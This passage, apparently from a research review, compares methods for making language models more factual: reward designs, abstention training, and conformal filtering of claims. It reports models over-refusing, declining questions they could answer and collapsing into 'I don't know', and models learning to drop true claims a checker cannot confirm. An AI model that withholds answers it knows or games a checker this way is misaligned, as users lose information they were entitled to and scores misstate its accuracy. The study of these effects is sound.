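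The counts also depend on how the checker treats claims it can't confirm. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged. Where the two agreed, they found support for 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted, but also for 35% of those it had rejected as unsupported.

If those error rates applied to Meta's experiment, the original model's answers would have contained about 30.5 true claims instead of 23.5, and the trained model's about 31.9 instead of 29.0. The increase in true claims would shrink from 23% to about 5%. At the same rates, the number of true claims in the Qwen biographies would fall from about 16 to 10 instead of staying constant. This correction is rough because training may change the error rates, and it is especially rough for the Qwen experiment, which used a different checker. But a model that learns to avoid whatever a checker can't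 confirm will omit obscure true facts along with false ones, and the checker will count both as errors removed. Even after the correction, false claims would still fall by about half in Meta's experiment and three-quarters in the Qwen experiment.

A steady win rate with the judges is some evidence that answers stayed relevant and readable, but very little evidence that they stayed accurate. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for a language model's rating of overall quality, the share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. No people checked the answers in Meta's experiment. Training and evaluation used different models to run VeriScore, which guards against the quirks of one model but not against flaws in the method.

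### What other teams found when they retrained the models

Three studies from 2026 trained models with versions of these rewards, and none reproduced the original gains in full.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, came closest to testing a stronger model. They trained five models with both rewards and measured precision and recall, using the recall formula from F1@K. These are the averages for three of the models over five sets of questions:

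| Model | Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| | Three-part | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| | All-or-nothing | 62.6% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.2% | 79.4% |
| | Three-part | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| | All-or-nothing | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| | Three-part | 64.9% | 81.1% |
| | All-or-nothing | 63.8% | 80.7% |

The largest model improved slightly on both axes. Llama gained a lot of recall without becoming more precise, so it must have added unsupported claims along with true ones. The results differ most for Qwen3-8B's biographies. Chen, Asai and colleagues more than doubled their precision, but in this study the all-or-nothing reward barely changed it, from 30.7% to 29.6%. Luo and colleagues used both rewards as baselines for their own method and may have tuned them less carefully, so the original result could still be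 right, but it is evidently hard to repeat. Even the largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, is small compared with the frontier systems of 2026.

Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model as Meta, but for only 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and they updated only a small set of added weights. Their first run also left the relevance term out of the reward. In that run, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general factual requests, while the number of true claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on general requests. A second run of the same length, with the relevance term included, changed the scores on long answers by less than two points. The reward hardly rose during the first run, so these results are weak evidence of what the full training would do.

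The second run had a side effect on SimpleQA's short questions. Abstentions fell from 81% to 41% and wrong answers rose from 15% to 53%, while right answers rose by less than two percentage points. The imitation stage before reinforcement learning caused nearly all of this. Training on detailed, carefully reasoned answers can evidently make a model less cautious when a question calls for a single fact.

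*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of lost content. Its all-or-nothing reward requires support for every sentence, so it is stricter than the earlier one, which only forbids contradictions. The researchers also wrote a checklist for each question and scored answers from 0 to 1, mainly by the share of required points they covered.

| Model and reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist score | Factual sentences |
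|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| All-or-nothing support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support plus checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| All-or-nothing support | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support plus checklist | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 |

Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers in both models, but the second model covered less than half as much of the checklist as before. If the evidence doesn't mention an obscure true statement, the statement passes a test for contradictions but fails a test for support. The stricter support reward should therefore push models harder toward saying little, although other differences in training could also explain the drop in coverage.

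### Rewarding the content that would otherwise disappear

The table also shows how much of that loss came from the reward. When half the reward was for support and half for the checklist, the 8-billion-parameter model had almost as many fully supported answers as with support alone, and its checklist score was nearly three times as high. The new reward therefore gave this model a better tradeoff between support and content. The smaller model also gained content but lost most of its improvement in support, so it mainly traded support for content.

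A checklist written by stronger models, as in that study, can include facts that the trained model never learned. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by building the list from the model's own answers. The original model answers each question eight times, a checker compares the claims with Wikipedia, and the supported claims go on the list after duplicates and minor points are removed. The reward then includes the share of the list that a new answer covers, along with terms for accuracy. The model can increase this share by stating facts it has already produced, so there is less incentive to guess. On Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this balanced precision and recall better than rewards based on FActScore, which consistently raised precision but lowered recall.

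Luo and colleagues changed the training examples instead of the reward. They labeled each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable by checking its claims, and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer using only the reliable steps. They then trained the model to produce both the labels and the rewritten answers. Qwen3-14B's precision rose from 62.7% to 72.5%, while recall fell only slightly, from 79.9% to 78.8%. However, the answers were 61% shorter, and because this measure of recall counts true claims only up to K, they could have lost true claims beyond K without lowering it.

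*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a simpler reward, which adds 1 for each true claim and subtracts a fixed penalty, ε, for every claim, true or false. Including a claim raises the expected reward if its probability of being true is above ε, so a developer who wants a 75% threshold can set ε to 0.75. Under a precision reward, the threshold instead depends on the quality of the rest of the answer. A fixed penalty also removes the advantage of stopping after one safe fact, since every further claim above the threshold adds to the expected total. But the reward doesn't measure whether the reader asked for a claim, so the facts about immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes would still earn full credit.

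## Training models to say they do not know: why it overshoots

Researchers tried to teach abstention by example before they tried rewarding it. Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model thousands of questions with correct answers and never "I don't know", so the model learns to answer every question, even when it hasn't learned the relevant facts. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) proposed using the model's mistakes to decide which training examples should include an admission of uncertainty.

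### The original recipe

R-Tuning has four steps:

1. The model answers every question in a training set once.
2. A program compares each reply with the known answer and separates the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.
3. The program adds "I am sure" to the answers in the right group and "I am unsure" to those in the wrong group.
4. The model trains on the edited examples in the usual way.

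This version keeps the correct answer to a doubtful question and only adds a warning. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with the warning. The later studies below train models on such replacements, which teaches them to give no answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The tuned models were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than ordinary fine-tuned models were on all questions. Their confidence also tended to rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the largest model scored 68.9 for this ranking, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. It kept a ten-point lead on subjects left out of training, and the team concluded that abstaining is a skill that carries over between tasks.

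But neither measure counts the right answers that the model stopped giving. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which this kind of training cut accuracy by over a third, from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

### Why the training overshoots

Suppose a training set includes questions about the birth dates of two obscure engineers, and the model gets one right and one wrong. The model represents the two questions almost identically, but the one it got right keeps its date as the answer and the one it got wrong is relabeled "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues call this a static conflict. They compared the model's internal representations of relabeled questions with those of questions that kept their answers, and found many near-identical pairs. A model that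 can't tell such questions apart may abstain on both.

The labels also go out of date, because they record what the model could answer before training, and training changes that. Zhu and colleagues call this mismatch a dynamic conflict. To measure it, they briefly trained LLaMA 3 8B on questions it already answered well. The probability it gave the right option then rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had been below 0.5. Any rise counts, even one from 0.20 to 0.25, so the share that went from wrong to right may be much smaller. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the share was only 12% to 23%, depending on how many questions they trained it on.

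A wrong reply is also weak evidence of ignorance. If a model gets a question right in seven tries out of ten, a single try will label the question unknown 30% of the time. Sampling more answers helps only if the threshold for counting a question as known is sensible. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) describes a training set in which, by default, a question counts as known only if the model's confidence is 100%. If confidence is the share of correct answers in ten samples, a question that the model gets right 90% of the time would be labelled unknown about 65% of the time. A lenient threshold causes the opposite error. If one right answer in 256 tries is enough, a question with a 1% success rate counts as known 92% of the time.

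Finally, "I don't know" is much easier to learn than the answers it replaces, because the same few words fit thousands of questions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiMo-7B, a small reasoning model from Xiaomi, learned to say this before it learned more answers. Its wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 steps of training, while its right answers hardly increased until later.

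Abstention can then spread to questions unrelated to the training set. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on factual questions using a replacement version of R-Tuning, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It abstained on 91% of the problems and solved 2%, although the original model had solved 83%. Abstention training doesn't explain the whole drop, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also lowered the score, to 16%. The abstention-trained model may therefore have been unable to solve most of the problems it declined.

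### Counting needless abstentions

To see overshoot, an evaluator has to compare the trained model with the original on the same questions. Suppose the original model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. Those 60 count as known and the other 40 as unknown. After abstention training, the results are:

| | Answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 60 known questions | 45, all right | 15 |
| 40 unknown questions | 10, all wrong | 30 |

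*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) defines an over-conservativeness score as the share of questions the model used to answer correctly on which it now abstains, here 15/60, or 25%. The prudence score is the share of questions the model can't answer on which it abstains, here 30/40, or 75%. The overall honesty score averages prudence with one minus over-conservativeness, which also gives 75%.

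Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, use precision and recall over known questions, which differ from the measures for long answers:

- precision = right answers ÷ all answers given = 45/55 = 82%
- recall = right answers ÷ (right answers + needless abstentions) = 45/60 = 75%
- F1 = the harmonic mean of the two = 78%

F1 simplifies to 2C/(2C + X + R), where C is the number of right answers, X the number of wrong ones and R the number of needless abstentions, so it penalizes a needless abstention as much as an error. The untrained model in this example never abstains. It has a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 75%. Training avoided 30 errors but also lost 15 right answers, and F1 rose by only three points. Someone who needs a drug dose would value that change much more than a three-point rise suggests.

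Both teams assume the original model knew the answer to every question it got right, including lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, so they count later abstentions on those questions as needless.

### Cleaning up the labels

A model that never abstains has no needless abstentions, so a remedy can reduce both errors and needless abstentions only in comparison with another model that abstains. Zhu and colleagues compared their own method, CRaFT, with simple relabeling. CRaFT discards wrongly answered questions if the model improves on them during the brief extra training. From the rest, it keeps the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. These are the results for LLaMA 3 8B:

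| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 67% |
| | Relabeling | 63.9% | 21.6% | 75% |
| | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 67% |
| | Relabeling | 45.4% | 13.2% | 77% |
| | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 80% |
| Natural Questions | None | 40.3% | 59.7% | 40% |
| | Relabeling | 17.2% | 25.6% | 40% |
| | CRaFT | 19.0% | 27.5% | 41% |

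Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a way to reduce over-abstention, but it gave fewer right answers than relabeling in seven of their eight comparisons across two models and four tests. On MMLU, it gave 10.6 fewer right answers and 12 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than relabeling did. That is worthwhile for anyone who minds an error about as much as they value a right answer, but it means the model abstains more often. The training data may be part of the reason, since both methods used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer.

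When tested on Natural Questions, the models trained on TriviaQA abstained on over half of the questions. Their accuracy on the questions they attempted stayed at about 40%, the same as if the original model had abstained at random. Fine-tuning itself again caused part of the poor result, since a model fine-tuned on ordinary TriviaQA answers got only 21% of Natural Questions right and 48.5% wrong.

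### Rewards with three levels

Reinforcement learning doesn't need fixed labels, because it scores the answers the model produces at that point in training. Wei and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right. They compared this with a two-level reward that gave −1 for both errors and abstentions.

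With the three-level reward, training makes a reply more likely if it scores above the group average, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. An abstention scores 0, so training makes abstaining more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones and less likely when right answers outnumber wrong ones. For example, if the model tries a question eight times and gives two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, the average is −1/8 and abstaining becomes more likely. Unlike a fixed "I don't know" label, the training target therefore changes with what the model knows.

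The models trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions written for systems that search for information. Wei and colleagues tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the averages without search:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, right | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong | Qwen2.5 7B, right | Qwen2.5 7B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| R-Tuning (replacement) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
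| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

With Llama, the three-level reward produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning on all four sets, including the three not used in training. This is the clearest case of a remedy that reduces errors while withholding less. With Qwen, the reward achieved both improvements only on CRAG. On the other three sets, it produced more right answers than R-Tuning but also more wrong ones. On Natural Questions, for example, Qwen answered twice as many questions with the reward as with R-Tuning, and about 48% of its answers were right in both cases.

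Llama still lost some right answers when trained with the three-level reward. Compared with the version trained with the two-level reward, which learned to attempt every question, it gave 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. On GSM8K, where R-Tuning had badly hurt performance, the three-level model abstained on under 3% of problems and solved 85%, slightly more than before training.

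The outcome depends on the reward for abstaining. On CRAG with search results supplied, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced right answers by 1.1 per hundred questions and wrong answers by 7.5. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 and wrong answers by only 3.6. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* likewise describes moderate rewards for abstaining as the safest choice, particularly for larger models.

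Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This made the average score slightly worse. They attribute this to the list of unknown questions staying fixed while the model kept learning, which is the dynamic conflict that Zhu and colleagues describe.

The three-level reward doesn't always work well. *KARL* (2026) describes abstention collapse in the same Llama model, trained on Natural Questions with a fixed three-level reward. Groups of replies that contained only errors and abstentions had the most influence on when the model learned to abstain, and in those groups abstaining always earns the higher reward. When every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing more to learn from that question. The small mathematics model that came to decline problems it used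 to solve every time had got stuck in a similar way.

### Learning to check an answer first

Altinisik and colleagues tried to improve the decision itself by training models to check their answers. Their method, VeriFY, teaches a model to write out this procedure before it replies:

1. Draft an answer.
2. Ask a related question that tests the draft, such as a rephrased version of the original.
3. Answer the related question.
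4. Answer the original question again.
5. Give the answer if the two attempts agree, and abstain if they conflict.

The training examples contain false drafts, which the model might memorize, so Altinisik and colleagues tried excluding the false text from the training objective. With this step, which they call masking, the model sees the errors but isn't trained to write them. They compared VeriFY with knowledge probing, which is related to R-Tuning and trains a model to abstain on questions it got wrong. The table gives results on TriviaQA. The F1 scores in the untrained rows are calculated assuming that the original models never abstained needlessly.

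| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Needless abstentions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0% (assumed) | 87.5 |
| | Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 86.4 |
| | VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 90.6 |
| | VeriFY, masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 79.9% | 14.8% | 0% (assumed) | 91.5 |
| | Knowledge probing | 70.2% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 88.5 |
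| | VeriFY, no masking | 73.8% | 10.4% | 6.7% | 89.6 |
| | VeriFY, masking | 75.8% | 9.7% | 5.3% | 91.0 |

For Gemma 2 9B, VeriFY without masking produced fewer errors and fewer needless abstentions than knowledge probing. Of the eight models in the study, which had 2 to 12 billion parameters, only Gemma 3 4B also improved on both counts. For most of the rest, VeriFY produced slightly more errors but many more right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, no version of VeriFY beat the untrained model's F1, because a model that starts with few errors has little to gain on a score that penalizes needless abstentions as heavily as errors.

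VeriFY also doesn't train the model to catch errors it repeats consistently, because Altinisik and colleagues discarded those examples from the training data. The remaining examples don't transfer well between model families. After training on examples generated by Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on only 0.3% of questions, presumably because the two models are uncertain about different things.

On three question sets outside the training data, VeriFY withheld far fewer known answers than knowledge probing but was less precise. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, VeriFY with masking kept 81% of the answers Gemma 2 9B knew, compared with 42% for knowledge probing. But only 56% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 65% for knowledge probing. Sampling several answers from the original model and abstaining when they disagreed did almost as well as VeriFY,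 keeping 79% of known answers with 56% of its answers right. That method requires more computation for each question but no additional training.

### How reasoning training removes abstention

Training can also make models abstain too little. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembles 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some have no known answer, some contain a false assumption, and others lack essential details. In one example, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. A model loses no correct answers by abstaining on such questions, so failing to abstain is simply an error.

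Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they came from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less often on average, even on mathematics and science questions, their specialty. The team also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on examples and human preferences mostly improved abstention, but the final stage, which rewarded answers that could be checked as correct, reduced it. That reward has the same flaw as ordinary benchmark scoring, because an abstention scores no higher than a wrong guess.

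The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' test, a system prompt listing situations that call for abstention helped both kinds of model without significantly increasing unwarranted abstentions.

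Those models are old by now, but the problem has persisted. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) tested models on items added to Minecraft after a cut-off date. When the models had no access to documents, turning on reasoning significantly reduced correct abstentions in 8 of 13 and significantly increased them in none. Instead of abstaining, the models most often denied that the item existed. The result changed when the researchers counted these denials as abstentions rather than errors. When the models could consult documents, reasoning had mixed effects, though denials still occurred. For instance, Qwen3 32B had older wiki pages to consult when asked about copper horse armor, but it replied that the armor wasn't a recognized item and so gave no protection.

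### Training on questions with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the same damage in four small models. Rewarding right answers to competition mathematics problems cut Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's abstention rate on unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. To try to restore the rate, they had OpenAI's o3-mini make 10% of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a number. "I don't know" earned 1 point on these problems and nothing on the others.

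| Test | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, standard | With 10% unanswerable | Llama 3.1 8B, standard | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained: unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Abstained: unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Right: GSM8K | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Right: MATH-500 | 72% | 72% | 43% | 40% |
| Right: AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

The losses on solvable problems are small compared with the gains in abstention, but they grow with the share of unanswerable training problems. When that share was 50%, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%. Faulty training problems may add to the loss, since a manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes were incorrect. The method also failed on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, which still abstained on only 1% of new unanswerable problems after training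 on a mixture with 10% unanswerable problems.

Shi and colleagues take the second row of the table as evidence that the skill generalizes from mathematics to facts. But they didn't test any answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to decline every question outside mathematics would also score 99%.

Wang and colleagues tested models on factual questions that have answers. They trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B on trivia questions and mathematics problems, and a quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable. The models received 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for an error. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's right answers rose from 34% to 45% and its wrong answers fell from 66% to 29%. MiMo-7B improved by similar amounts. However, some of the training questions came from TriviaQA, and results were more mixed on SimpleQA, which wasn't used in training. Qwen3-4B's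 errors on SimpleQA fell from 71% to 13%, but its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. The researchers didn't check how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.

The same training also rewarded accuracy in long answers, and the models became more cautious there too. Qwen3-4B declined to write about 30% of the biographies requested. On LongFact, its answers shrank from 22.6 claims to 14.7, while the share of true claims rose from 90% to 97%. On average, each answer lost about six true claims and two false ones.

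In a further test, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts. When they left it out of every test prompt, the model's score on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, which is a sensible precaution, but the result suggests that the model had learned to follow an instruction rather than to recognize when it lacked an answer.

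## Writing to a required level of accuracy: conformal filtering and factuality-controlled generation

Abstention training builds a fixed amount of caution into a model, so a reader can't ask for a stricter or looser biography of Edda Korvin. Conformal factuality lets someone set the required accuracy, then see how much of the answer remains. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapted the method from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labeled examples to turn a model's confidence scores into a guarantee.

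### Setting the cut-off with ten labeled answers

The method needs a calibration set, which is a batch of answers whose claims people have already labeled true or false. It then works as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into claims.
2. The system gives each claim a confidence score. In the most promising version, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same question, and the score was the number of those answers that contained the claim.
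3. For each labeled answer, the system records the score of the highest-scoring false claim. This is the answer's safe cut-off, because deleting every claim at or below it leaves nothing false.
4. The system sorts the safe cut-offs and picks one that covers the required share of answers.
5. From each new answer, the system deletes every claim at or below the chosen cut-off, and a language model joins the rest into prose.

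Suppose ten labeled biographies have safe cut-offs of 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. The biography with a cut-off of 0 has no false claims. For a target of 80%, the rule multiplies 0.8 by 11, one more than the number of biographies, and rounds the result, 8.8, up to 9. It then selects the ninth-lowest cut-off, which is 0.80.

The extra one stands for the new answer, whose safe cut-off is unknown. If all eleven answers are random draws from the same source, that cut-off is equally likely to have any of the eleven ranks, so it is no higher than the ninth known cut-off in 9 cases out of 11, or 82% of the time.

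Here is what each target might do to Korvin's draft, which had 24 true claims and 6 false ones:

| Target | Cut-off | Claims kept | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 95% | None high enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 70% target, Korvin's biography is one of the allowed failures. At 95%, the rule requires the eleventh cut-off, but there are only ten, so the system has to delete everything. A higher target needs a larger calibration set.

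The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. Random scores would meet the target too, but they would force the system to delete far more true claims.

### What the guarantee covers

An 80% target means that at least 80% of filtered answers, on average, contain no false claim. The target counts whole answers rather than individual claims, so an answer with one error is as much a failure as an answer with ten. Mohri and Hashimoto also derived a version that guarantees a chosen share of true claims, but they found little benefit from it.

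The average can hide large differences between questions. A system could be 90% reliable overall but 97.5% reliable on the four-fifths of its questions that concern famous people and 60% on the rest. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) tested for this on 8,516 biographies by GPT-3.5 Turbo, grouping people by how often readers viewed their Wikipedia pages. The original method was less reliable for obscure people. A corrected version, which sets the cut-off according to features of the question, was about equally reliable at every level of fame. It kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones, so readers lose the most content about the people who are hardest to look up.

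The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled 50 answers for each of three tasks and repeatedly split them in half, setting the cut-off on one half and testing it on the other. The average result was close to the target, but the standard deviation across splits was about nine percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers. Still, a developer who labels a small set once and reuses the cut-off may get noticeably less than the stated level.

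The guarantee also fails to hold when the questions or the model change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set cut-offs using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, especially at high targets and most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough such false claims to the calibration set restored the share to the target but left many more answers empty.

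### How much of the answer survives

In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims before filtering, and deleting around half of the claims raised that to about 80%. On real search questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by roughly 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting only about a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain.

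Two of their examples show what deletion does to a text. In the first, GPT-4 was adding three powers of the imaginary number *i* and got one wrong. The filter removed the bad step and left a sum with one term still to work out, so the reader can see what is missing. In the second, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes, listed four people with that name, and said it needed more information to identify the right one. The filtered answer describes only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Every remaining claim is true, but a reader who meant a different John Estes would get the wrong man's biography without a warning.

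Later tests at higher targets found much heavier losses. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered answers from systems that search several times, using what they find to write the next query. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA and TriviaQA:

| Target | HotpotQA, claims kept | HotpotQA, answers not empty | TriviaQA, claims kept | TriviaQA, answers not empty |
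|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 80% | 81% | 93% |
| 90% | 28% | 52% | 60% | 78% |
| 95% | 5% | 11% | 31% | 48% |

An empty answer contains no false claim, so it counts as a success. At the 95% target, 97% of the HotpotQA answers passed, but among answers that still had text after filtering, only 78% passed. Out of a hundred questions, roughly 8 got a fully supported answer, 3 got an answer with an unsupported claim, and 89 got a blank. Without the filter, at least 55 would have got a fully supported answer.

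Two features of the experiment make the method look worse than it has to. Each calibration set had only 30 answers, so at a 95% target the cut-off is the highest of the 30 safe cut-offs, and a single bad answer determines how much is deleted from all the others. The effective target is therefore 30/31, or nearly 97%, which matches the measured rates. The confidence score was also crude. It multiplied a retrieved document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, so a false claim with the right vocabulary can score well.

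Chen, Chen and colleagues found that every scoring method they compared on biographies kept few true claims at high targets, although better scores should help. Larger scoring models weren't reliably better. Within the Qwen3 family, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion at preserving enough information to answer the question. The systems had received a reference text that contained the answer, so an empty reply was a failure of the filter rather than a sensible admission of ignorance.

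Results are again more favorable in mathematics. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) sets a stricter standard by also requiring each remaining step to follow from the remaining steps before it. At 90% factuality by this standard, the method kept at least 80% of the claims. A wrong step in a proof may be easier to detect than a wrong birth date, so this result is weak evidence about biographies.

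### Fixing the content and letting the guarantee vary

Cherian and colleagues found two ways to keep more text, one of which is to improve the confidence score. They combined four existing scores, including how often a claim recurs in repeated answers and how early it appears, and learned the weights that kept the most claims. On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of claims kept at a 90% target rose from 24% to 39%. This improves the tradeoff between accuracy and informativeness, since readers get more content with the same guarantee.

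The other approach aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer, then states the probability that the result contains no errors. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", the original method, which fixes the target probability at 90% in advance, deleted almost everything. The adaptive version kept nearly the whole answer and stated a probability of 63%. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured rates well.

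The adaptive version mostly moves along the existing frontier, but it shows where each answer sits on it. For the vaccine answer, the reader learns that there is a 37% chance of at least one error, but not whether the doubtful part is the minimum age or the interval between doses. The 63% also depends on imperfect labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, and for many questions a language model had written the reference, so a true claim could count as an error if the reference omitted it.

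For biographies, the scores were less closely related to whether claims were true. To keep at least 80% of the claims and still have a reasonable probability of meeting the promise, Cherian and colleagues had to loosen it to "at most three false claims". They suggest that this suits tasks where errors do little harm, such as vacation recommendations.

### Training a model to write to a stated level

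A filter works on an answer that already exists. Gong and colleagues instead train a model to write to a required level of accuracy from the start, an approach they call factuality-controlled generation. The user states a percentage along with the question, and the answer should contain as much information as possible while keeping at least that share of its claims true.

No suitable training examples existed, so they made some from the model's own biographies:

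1. Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, writes a biography, and GPT-4 splits it into claims.
2. Mistral judges whether each claim is true or false. The probability it gives to "True" is the claim's confidence score.
3. A program deletes the lowest-scoring claims one by one until the share of true claims, checked against Wikipedia, reaches the required level.
4. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims, keeping the original phrasing where it can.

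They repeated this for ten levels from 10% to 100%, producing 3,302 training examples from the biographies of 450 people. If no set of remaining claims could reach a level, the program made no example for it, so the training data didn't cover how to respond when the model lacked the knowledge to comply.

The first of the two measures is adherence, the share of answers that reach the requested level. The second is informativeness, which the experiment counts as the number of claims, true or false. These are the adherence results on people the model hadn't seen in training:

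| Requested level | No level stated | Level stated in the prompt | Trained, level stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Stating an accuracy level in the prompt didn't help the untrained model. The wording may be part of the reason. The prompt asked for "information that you deem 90% confident", which describes how sure the model should be of each claim, but the score measured the share of claims that were true.

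Training helped, but the model still missed the requested level in more than three-quarters of its answers. At 80%, the improvement over stating no level was about five people out of 183. An answer whose claims are all true also satisfies a request for 80%, so a user who wants 80% would do better to ask for 100%. The model has evidently learned to be more cautious when the number is higher, but its accuracy doesn't match the number requested.

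The trained model was slightly ahead of the prompted one at most settings on the plot of accuracy against number of claims, though Gong and colleagues describe the gap as small. They tested no other model, so a stronger one might follow the levels more closely.

Luo and colleagues train models to label which of their reasoning steps are reliable and answer from those. This also produces finished prose, but the developer sets the required level of accuracy during training. In the training data, a step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a threshold. In theory, the best threshold is again L/(1 + L), where L is now the penalty for a wrong claim. In practice, the researchers chose the threshold with the best combined score for precision and recall, and moderate thresholds did best.

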